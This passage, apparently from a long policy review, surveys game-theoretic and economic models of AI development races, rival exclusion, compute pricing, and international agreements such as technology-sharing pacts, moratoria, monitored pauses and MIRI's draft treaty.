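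Openness can't sustain pacing when the hazard is too low to make pacing worthwhile. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. But racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, even when the danger is severe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models.

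### Waiting for the other to stop

Faster news can also do harm if the rivals distrust each other. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a company that stops can never restart and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If the news is immediate and each company knows the other is rational, neither goes beyond the point where a company would stop if its rival did. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

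With very slow news, racing forever also becomes an equilibrium. In their main numerical example, this requires an average delay about 15 times as long as a disaster would take to strike. Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose each company believes there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. Measured in the average time a disaster takes to strike, the results are:

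- If the average delay is longer than about 2.3, the companies may both stop at once or both race forever.
- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If it is shorter than about 0.6, stopping first can become worthwhile. Both companies may stop at once, and there is a ceiling on the chance that two rational companies race forever. The ceiling is about 90% at a delay of 0.5 and still about 30% with instant news.

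When news of a rival's actions arrives moderately fast, a company loses little by racing until the rival has proved that it has stopped. If both companies do this, neither stops. Very fast news eases the problem because a company that stops first doesn't have to wait long for a rational rival to follow. With these numbers, faster news backfires only if each company thinks there is less than about a 12% chance that its rival is rational, so the result gives little reason to oppose monitoring unless distrust is deep.

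### When the fear of disaster drops out

In the models so far, a greater danger often makes rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion for two states that are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy it gets a prize *V* if it is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss *D*. Deployment costs *I*. In a winner-takes-all race, the expected payoffs are

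$$\text{first}=\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad \text{second}=-(1-\pi)D$$

Because the expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, each state prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let the prize be 100, the loss 200, the cost 10 and the chance of safety 60%. Going first is worth −30 and going second −80. Both states would get 0 if neither deployed, yet each has a reason to deploy before the other. Doubling the loss lowers both payoffs but leaves the advantage of going first at 50.

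The "Saviour's Trap", in which a state believes that it is the safer developer, adds a further reason to race. This added incentive equals *D*, the loss from disaster, times the difference between the two chances of safety. If the state in the example puts its rival's chance of safety at only 40%, its advantage from going first rises from 50 to 90. Doubling *D* then raises that advantage to 130. A state that fears disaster more will therefore race harder if it trusts itself more than its rival. The paper concludes that a limited AI accident could speed up the race instead of making everyone more cautious.

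All of this assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that acceleration is the default once a race is under way. But if the rival might wait too, the loss from disaster no longer cancels out when a state compares waiting with going first. In the example with equal safety, waiting is better if the chance that the rival also waits is above about 63%. Doubling the loss from disaster lowers that threshold to 31%. A worse disaster then makes restraint easier, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

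The paper also argues, without a formal model, that reliable monitoring would have different effects at different stages. Early on, a leader that can see its rival is years from deployment has time to put safety first. Near the end, a laggard that can see the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. This last-minute "breakout" resembles the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe, although their laggard is dangerous mainly because it knows less about the technology.

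### Where the models agree and why they differ

In all the models with a shared disaster, a developer's willingness to hold back can depend on what it expects its rival to do in the meantime. The models differ on what happens when one side's success does more harm to the other. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, more enmity never lowers the risk, and in the preemption model, states are slower to deploy if the loser gets a share of the prize. But in both models by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint can become easier when a rival's progress cuts profits more deeply, because both developers then earn less if they race.

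The models' results on danger differ largely because they treat the end of the race differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster would end the profits a company earns every day, so a higher hazard gives the company more reason to slow down. In the preemption model, a state that holds back gains nothing and remains exposed to its rival's mistakes. The first model better fits companies that sell AI services, and the second better fits states that expect AI to give one of them lasting dominance. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but this would require both governments to believe that the race has no decisive winner.

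The models disagree about how the gap affects risk because they make different assumptions about what a laggard can do. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can cause a disaster while still behind. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is too weak to gamble, and can be highest when it is hostile and just capable enough to do so. A restriction that slowed a rival without stopping it could leave the rival in that position. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard is harmless until it catches up, and the danger comes from a leader that won't give up its lead. A large gap can therefore discourage a laggard from acting recklessly while making the leader less willing to pause.

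None of these models lets the two sides disagree about who is ahead. Stafford and colleagues assume that each state knows the other's level. Fudenberg and Koh come closest with hidden models, because a company that sees only its rival's released models may think the two are level when it has already fallen behind. But both companies still know the history they start from and how long the lag is.

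## Models of shutting rivals out

In the models so far, leaders can race, slow down or cut corners, but they can't keep a rival out. Economists have studied exclusion since at least the 1950s, in markets where an established firm (the incumbent) faces a possible newcomer (the entrant). Their models show when excluding the entrant is worth the cost to the incumbent.

### Investing before the rival arrives

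An incumbent can threaten to flood the market if anyone enters, but an entrant will ignore the threat if carrying it out would hurt the incumbent. In the economist Michael Spence's 1977 model, the incumbent builds spare capacity and keeps it idle as a warning. Avinash Dixit found a flaw in this model. Once the entrant had arrived, the incumbent would no longer want to use the spare capacity, as *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, explains.

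In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979), the incumbent instead makes an investment that changes its later incentives. Once a firm has paid for a factory, each extra unit is cheap to make, so the firm will keep its output high even if a competitor enters. A potential entrant foresees this and may stay away.

In a made-up market, let the price be 100 minus total output, and let each unit cost 30 for capacity and 10 to produce. An incumbent with no rival in sight builds 30 units of capacity and earns 900. An entrant has the same costs per unit but must also pay a fixed cost to set up. Dixit's reasoning then gives three cases:

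- If the fixed cost is 225 or more, the entrant stays out anyway and the incumbent need do nothing.
- If it is between 100 and 225, the incumbent can keep the entrant out by building up to 40 units. This lowers its profit to between 800 and 900, but sharing the market would leave it only 450.
- If it is below 100, no believable amount of capacity keeps the entrant out, so the incumbent has to share.

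Exclusion is most profitable when the fixed cost is just under 225, because the incumbent then has to do little to keep the rival out. In general, the easier entry is, the more an incumbent has to distort its investment to prevent it, and at some point it may prefer to accommodate the entrant (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022). If the fixed cost stands for how far behind a laggard is, a very large lead makes exclusion unnecessary, and a very small one makes it too expensive or impossible.

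The incumbent in this example uses all the capacity it builds. But *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) found that when firms commit to capacity and then compete on price, an incumbent can keep rivals out and still have idle capacity.

### Buying up the next technology

An incumbent can also try to get a new technology before the entrant does. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that a monopolist will spend more than a newcomer to get a patent, even if the monopolist is worse at research. In the market above, two equal firms that entered at the same time would earn 400 each. If the newcomer gets a patent that lets it enter, the monopolist's profit falls from 900 to 400. The monopolist will therefore pay up to 500 for the patent, which it may never use, while the newcomer will pay at most 400.

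This argument depends on the higher bidder being sure to win. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, found that when research is uncertain, the incumbent gets the patent less than half the time. The incumbent keeps earning money from its old product until somebody succeeds, so it is in less of a hurry than a newcomer, which has no such income to replace.

Uncertainty about a rival's costs makes the incumbent invest earlier. In Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, the challenger knows everything about the incumbent, but the incumbent doesn't know what the investment would cost the challenger. Even a small chance that the challenger will move first makes the incumbent invest very early, at the point where it would do just as well by letting the challenger win. Ignorance of a rival's position therefore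 strengthens the incentive to pre-empt it, whereas luck in research weakens that incentive.

An incumbent can sometimes buy a rival instead of shutting it out. A monopoly earns more than two competing firms together, so Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, expect a successful entrant to license its invention to the incumbent or sell itself. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, shows that if firms can resell patents, the more efficient entrant always wins the race and pre-emptive patenting never happens. One firm still ends up with the market. AI companies can make such deals with each other, subject to competition law, but governments mostly can't, because one country can't buy another's AI industry.

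### Raising a rival's costs

A leader can gain without driving its rivals out. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs enough. Suppose a new rule costs the leader 2 per unit and its rival 6. If the rival cuts its output and the market price rises by 3, the leader earns 1 more on every unit it sells. Unlike in a price war, the leader doesn't have to lose money first and recover it after the rival has gone.

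Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, identify computing power, data, talent and intellectual property as things that a leading AI company's competitors would find hard to replace. They also warn that incumbents may lobby for rules that deter newcomers, which critics accuse AI companies of doing when they call for regulation. Training a model is a large fixed cost and running it is cheap, so a company with many customers can pay less per customer for compliance than a small one.

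The same logic can apply to states, though the gain is a wider lead rather than a higher price. An export ban reduces sales for the leader's own chip companies, but a government may accept that if the ban hurts the laggard more.

### How the number of competitors affects risk

In these economic models, excluding rivals benefits the incumbent and harms customers, and nobody can cause a disaster. If the technology is dangerous, having fewer competitors may also reduce the risk for everyone.

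The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues cover any number of teams. At an enmity of 0.9, and with no luck in the race, they give these risks of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | Unknown | 20% | 68% |
| 1.44 | Private | 49.5% | 74% |
| 1.44 | Public | 49.5% | 73% |
| 10 | Unknown | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | Private | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | Public | 9% | 20% |

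Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams don't know their capabilities, each of five has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety than it would in a race of two. When everyone can see the gap, the danger comes from the best two teams being close together, which is more likely with more teams. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities vary widely, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With an enmity of 0.9, five teams are safer than two once μ, the range of capabilities, is above about 6.6.

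Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Like exclusion, a merger removes a competitor, but it can also reduce enmity that exclusion may leave in place.

The effect of shutting out a rival on the leader's safety also depends on which rival is shut out. Suppose information is public, luck doesn't affect the outcome, and three teams have capabilities of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up, so at an enmity of 0.9 it chooses a safety of 0.33. Shutting out the weakest team doesn't change that choice, but shutting out the runner-up widens the lead to 0.8 and raises the leader's safety to 0.89. By this logic, an established company doesn't become more careful by keeping small start-ups out of the market.

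Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that having more competitors is riskier, but for a different reason. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more companies, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

They also find that above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

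This critical size determines whether restricting resources makes the race safer. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few competitors it can also lower the risk, because companies can do more safety work alongside their capability work. A limit on compute could therefore make a small group of companies less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, whereas a chip restriction that leaves every competitor in the race with fewer resources does neither.

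### Prizes and shared hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between companies numerically. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research, devotes 5% to safety and uses the rest to serve customers. A disaster at any company wipes out what all of them stand to gain, and a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

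A company slows down only if a month of delay reduces the hazard, added up over the whole period, by more than a certain amount. Gan calls this amount the hurdle. For *N* evenly matched companies it is

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term grows with *N* because each company counts only its own fraction of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals from whom to take the prize, even though the prize makes up a smaller share of the total. Gan's main scenario gives these results:

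| Companies | Hurdle (per month) | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule gives all three companies the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. It improves safety far more than removing one company does, because the two that remain still compete for the prize. Restraint by a single company also achieves little. If only one company adopts the common-rule share, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is still 57%.

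In the model, sharing can work better than exclusion. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Gan admits that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

These figures are illustrative and don't predict a real race. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three companies would spend half their compute on research. If the risk from three racing companies is set at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

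The effect of adding companies also depends on what each one brings. In Gan's model, each company brings its own compute, while in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies share a fixed pool. The table assumes that total hazard doesn't rise just because there are more companies. If each company instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, each may slow down as competitors join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

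Competitors have to agree on a common rule, and their agreement can conflict with antitrust law. Gan's model supports treating agreements on the pace of research or on safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. The model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to conduct safety audits and meet regularly on standards. Gan notes that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

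### A leader with nobody behind it

If a leader shut out every rival, it would no longer be in a race, but its dissatisfied customers would have no competitor to turn to. Askell and colleagues think a company able to keep out all future competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop AI responsibly, though not zero. It would still have reason to avoid lawsuits, regulation and any disaster large enough to harm the company.

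Vipra and Korinek argue that a dominant company may take more account of the risks it creates and feel less pressure to release products early. But if much of the economy relies on one company's model, a single fault can spread throughout the economy, and the company may gain influence over its regulators. They suggest regulating the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with required standards for safety and access. If rivals were shut out, outside supervision would then have to replace the discipline that competition had provided.

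### Making compute cheaper or dearer

Most restrictions raise a rival's costs without removing it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this through the price of compute. An outside authority, such as a government, sets the price, and each developer decides how much compute to buy for performance (*X*ₚ) and for safety (*X*ₛ). Performance *p* and safety *s* are

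$$p=BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}$$

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are *s*, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

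When developers are identical, more expensive compute increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster cut both uses of compute to a quarter of their previous levels. If θ is 2, the chance rises to 89%, because the system is now so much less capable that it needs less safety work. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 74%.

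Favouring one developer has less regular effects. If its compute is cheap enough, safety approaches certainty, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford plenty of safety work. A smaller subsidy can make things worse. Suppose one developer is twice as productive as the other and the authority halves the price of compute for one of them:

- If capability makes safety only a little harder and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the stronger one is worse than helping the weaker one. The wider gap leads the weaker developer to cut corners.
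- If capability makes safety much harder, helping the stronger developer is the better choice, because it faces less pressure and can be more careful. In the case that Jensen and colleagues plot, though, helping neither is safest when θ is very high.

Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire. If two developers differ only in how costly they consider a disaster, it is often safer to help the less cautious one, because it cuts corners on safety when it falls behind, while the more cautious one tends not to.

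An embargo can leave a rival unable to compete, but unlike a subsidy, it doesn't give the leader cheap compute for safety work, so the result for very large subsidies doesn't necessarily carry over. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically over many sets of assumptions but did not prove them. They also assumed that the prize for winning is fixed, whereas a developer that valued faster progress for its own sake might spend its cheap compute on that instead of on safety.

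### A restriction that backfires

These results suggest that a restriction's effect depends on how far behind it leaves the laggard. If a laggard that was close loses hope of catching up, it may give up, which lets the leader be careful. If the restriction only slows the laggard, it stays in the race and has more reason to cut corners, like the laggard that gambles in the model by Stafford and colleagues. It also still counts as a competitor, so the restriction doesn't bring the benefit of having fewer competitors.

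The restriction may also raise enmity, which can outweigh the benefit of a wider gap. Suppose, for illustration, that it widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's safety, given by min(1, Δ/η) when the gap is public and there is no luck, and its expected payoff both fall from 0.60 to 0.44. The risk of disaster rises from 40% to 56%.

In this formula, a restriction lowers safety if it raises enmity proportionally more than it widens the gap, unless the gap is still at least as large as the enmity. At the new enmity of 0.9, the gap would have to reach 0.54 to restore the original safety and 0.9 to allow full precautions. A weak restriction could therefore reduce the leader's safety even if a severe one would increase it. But a severe restriction might also raise enmity more, and none of the models describes how enmity responds to exclusion.

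### Who gets to choose exclusion

In the economic models of Spence, Dixit, Gilbert and Newbery, and Salop and Scheffman, the incumbent decides whether to exclude its rival. No developer in this section's AI models has that choice. Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of competitors in advance, as does Gan. Jensen and colleagues have an outside authority set prices and let nobody enter or quit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine consolidation and resource limits as public policies. A reader can infer from these models how exclusion would change the risk, but not when an AI leader would choose it.

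The economic models show when excluding rivals is profitable, but they leave out the risk of a disaster that would harm both the incumbent and its rivals. An AI leader that fears such a disaster has a further reason to want its rival out of the race, and it may be willing to share some of its discoveries if the rival leaves, as in the pact mentioned earlier.

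## Models of agreements between unequal rivals

Two rivals can both prefer a deal to a race and still fail to reach one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Two of his answers also apply to technology races. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and either side may break its promises once power shifts.

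### Why bargains fail

In a made-up example, two states can race for a prize worth 1 or agree to divide it. The leader has a 60% chance of winning, and each side loses 0.1 by racing, whoever wins. Racing is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the laggard, so both prefer any division that gives the leader between 0.5 and 0.7 to racing.

Now suppose the laggard thinks the leader's chance is only 30%. The laggard then values the race at 0.6 and will leave the leader no more than 0.4, so no division satisfies both. The leader can't correct the laggard's estimate by announcing its true strength, because a weaker state would make the same claim to get better terms. It could prove its strength by opening its laboratories, but that might let the laggard catch up.

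Bargains can fail even when both sides have complete information. Suppose the prize and the costs recur every year, and both states know that the leader's chance will rise to 90% next year. Racing will then be worth nothing to the laggard, so the leader will be able to cut its share to zero. Racing now would bring the laggard 0.3 a year, or 3 over ten years, whereas it would get only 1 even if the leader gave it the whole prize in the first year. The leader would be willing to promise a fair share for all ten years, but nobody could enforce that promise.

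### Not knowing who will be ahead

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that uncertainty can help people agree, because someone who can't tell how a lasting rule will affect them has reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. The political scientist Oran Young applied this idea, known as the "veil of uncertainty," to international regimes, the sets of rules that states negotiate to manage shared problems.

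Suppose a limit on AI training would leave whichever state ends up ahead 1 unit worse off and the other 3 units better off. A state with an even chance of leading expects to gain 1 unit, so it signs. A state that knows it will lead refuses. A state expects to gain from signing only if it puts its chance of leading below 75%. If both states are overconfident and put their own chance at 80%, each expects to lose 0.2 units and neither signs.

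Fearon's argument and the veil of uncertainty concern different kinds of ignorance. In Fearon's argument, agreement is harder when each side has private information about itself. The veil makes agreement easier when both sides are equally unsure where they will stand, the rule will last long enough for positions to change, and neither side can easily rewrite it later. A laboratory's unreleased models are private information today, but nobody knows which country will lead in ten years. States should therefore find it easier to agree on a limit that starts later than on one that binds today's leader immediately.

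States eventually learn who is ahead. A state that signed an agreement while unsure of its position may want to leave when it finds itself in the lead, so uncertainty helps more with signing an agreement than with keeping it.

### Trading discoveries for restraint

A promise is easier to believe if the party making it has a continuing reason to keep it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model the pact mentioned earlier, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

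In one model, two states accumulate AI discoveries. Research costs money, succeeds with a fixed probability and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A discovery brings its owner a steady benefit, which the states split if both have the discovery. Any new discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings a lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

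Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing permanently. The laggard receives technology that has already been tested, without having to develop it, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

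As the gap grows, this pact appeals more to the laggard, which has less chance of catching up, and less to the leader, which would probably win a race anyway. In one example that Stafford and Trager plot, both sides prefer the pact only when the gap is two discoveries. The laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers to race if it is three or more ahead.

This middle range exists only if the prize is large. The leader shares because it fears losing, so the worse defeat would be, the wider the gap at which it will share. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing in the example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader never offers it. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race, with or without a pact. If they are very large, there is no gap at which both sides want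 the pact.

An entry restriction could therefore prevent an agreement. In the example, if it widened the gap from two discoveries to three, the leader would no longer want to share, and the laggard would keep racing.

The leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stay out, but a single payment doesn't work because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail. While the laggard does no research, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point, so the leader plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning repeats back to the first day, so the deal never starts. Sharing discoveries avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Regular payments fail in this way when ordinary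 discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. In some other cases, only payment works.

*The IAEA Solution* also tests how much each side needs to see of the other's research. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would reveal the research. The pact can survive if transformative AI is many steps away or if accidents are likely or very harmful. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. A run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to share, which looks like cheating and ends the deal. In each version, only one side is unable to observe the other, so neither shows that a pact could survive without monitoring. Stafford and Trager think real agreements would often need at least a way to detect large-scale cheating.

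The pact restrains only the laggard, so the leader goes on to build transformative AI alone. Stafford and Trager expect that the leader would feel less pressure to cut corners on safety without a competitor, but they don't model spending on safety. Their precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also let the leading states keep the weapons that other members agreed to forgo.

### When each side would rather pause

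A moratorium asks the leader to stop as well. In the model of a superintelligence moratorium by Roussel and colleagues, described earlier, a state whose rival is pausing prefers to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P-1$$

As before, *C* is the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of a safe win, σ is the amount of luck, and 0.15 is the risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and resembles enmity. *P* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader's rival has a small *P* and the laggard's rival has a large one, so the leader needs less fear of disaster to pause.

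In this model, one state still wins even if both join the moratorium. With a winner-takes-all prize, σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.3, the laggard has a 5% chance of winning if both pause and an 18% chance if it races while the leader pauses. A laggard that joins the moratorium therefore accepts that it will probably lose, in exchange for safety.

The formulas give these thresholds for the same prize and luck:

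| Gap | Stable for both to pause if *C* is at least | Stable for both to race if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | Never |

A wider gap makes the laggard harder to persuade not to race, but makes trust less important. For some values of *C*, both states may race merely because each expects the other to. The range of these values is much narrower at a gap of 0.1 than for equal states, and it disappears at gaps above about 0.13. At a gap of 0.3, the laggard races alone if *C* is below 3.9, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

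Reducing the winner's advantage makes it easier to bring the laggard into an agreement. At a gap of 0.3, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the laggard's threshold from 3.9 to 2.5. Doubling the amount of luck while keeping *W* at 1 lowers the threshold to 1.9, because racing then less than doubles the laggard's chance of winning instead of almost quadrupling it.

The laggard is the main obstacle in the moratorium model, whereas in *The IAEA Solution* it can be the leader. This is because a leader that is well ahead will probably still win after pausing, so it gives up little by being cautious, but under the technology-sharing pact it has to keep giving away discoveries.

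Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving towards the conditions for a moratorium, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since November 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government thinks a catastrophe would be several times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

### How a leader could promise not to abuse its lead

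A rival that is behind may refuse to stay behind because it fears what the leader will do with its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which other states expect American AI to give the United States lasting dominance and consider attacking it first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never threaten their survival.

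Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, since new governments take office and leaders who are restrained now may not stay so once dominance is possible.

Patell and Guest sort the possible signals by when the government pays for them and whether it can avoid the cost:

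- A public pledge costs nothing unless the government breaks it. In their formal game, it works only if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from dominance. Voters may not punish a broken promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries may no longer be able to.
- Money spent at the start, or on a fixed schedule, proves little. An aggressive government would spend it too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant.
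- A deposit that the government forfeits if it misbehaves is more promising. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word.

The deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance, and a dominant country might take it back. A stronger option would be to make abuse impossible, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret system existed.

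Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure how strong the United States will become. Suppose domination would do a rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war 30. The rival attacks only if it puts the chance of domination above 30%. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring such power, a 60% chance that the United States will get it first and a 50% chance that the United States would abuse it, the combined chance is 15%. If it became certain of the first two, the combined chance would rise to 50% and it would attack, even though its view of American intentions had not changed. Evidence of a large lead can therefore undo reassurance that had been working. Patell and Guest note that some restraint measures carry the same risk, since new rules for AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are close.

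Restraint of this kind is valuable in an agreement because it could lower enmity, and in most of the earlier models rivals take more care when enmity is lower. The restraint doesn't itself make AI systems safer or slow their development.

### Why time runs out on a pause

An agreement to pause also requires that each side be able to respond if the other cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long that ability lasts. In this model, the laggard starts six months behind, and copying the leader accounts for 81% of its initial progress. There is less to copy as the gap closes, so the laggard needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

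During a joint pause, the gap in capability stays fixed, but both countries keep adding compute, which doubles every six months. The later a laggard starts cheating, therefore, the faster it catches up. The leader has until then to discover the cheating and restart development.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if its rival finds out in time, both end up racing and get 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%. If inspectors would uncover cheating at a rate of *m* per month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, this requires

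$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1}{2.5-1}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}$$

Each country pays 27*m* for the monitoring. Cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay more than that:

| Month of the pause | Laggard's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Voluntary cooperation then ends, although the visible gap hasn't changed. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, and if it costs twice as much, the pause never starts. If restarting takes two months, cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. If the laggard makes a verified promise to match the leader's safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because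 a safer pause is worth more to both.

Closely matched rivals have less time for an agreement. A laggard that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the standard monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could start, but the formulas imply that it would last only about five months.

In this model, restrictions could delay the laggard's catching up. Halving the rate at which the laggard absorbs the leader's discoveries adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. But a stronger leader can make the agreement less attractive to the laggard. In the standard case, each side expects half the control over the future whether both pause or both race. If the leader expects 60%, the laggard has less to gain from honouring the pause, and cooperation ends at month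 2.9 instead of 18.9.

In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80% in a race and 2.3% after a 36-month joint pause. With those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to do so isn't believable. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after safety research has made a race less deadly. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration.

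The argument also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the simulation, a laggard that overtakes a paused leader still finishes second once the leader restarts. If only the final order mattered, the laggard would have little reason to cheat. The finding that response time shrinks is more robust, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. Response time would shrink more slowly under an agreement that also capped the number of chips.

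### A draft agreement that limits everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

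The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban would have ruled out training some models already on the market in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models. MIRI explains that nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, so it prefers a limit well below the frontier.

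The limits are the same for everyone, but the sacrifices differ:

| | Gives up | Keeps or gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The chance to extend its lead with larger models and new methods | Its existing models and chips, and a founding seat on the governing council |
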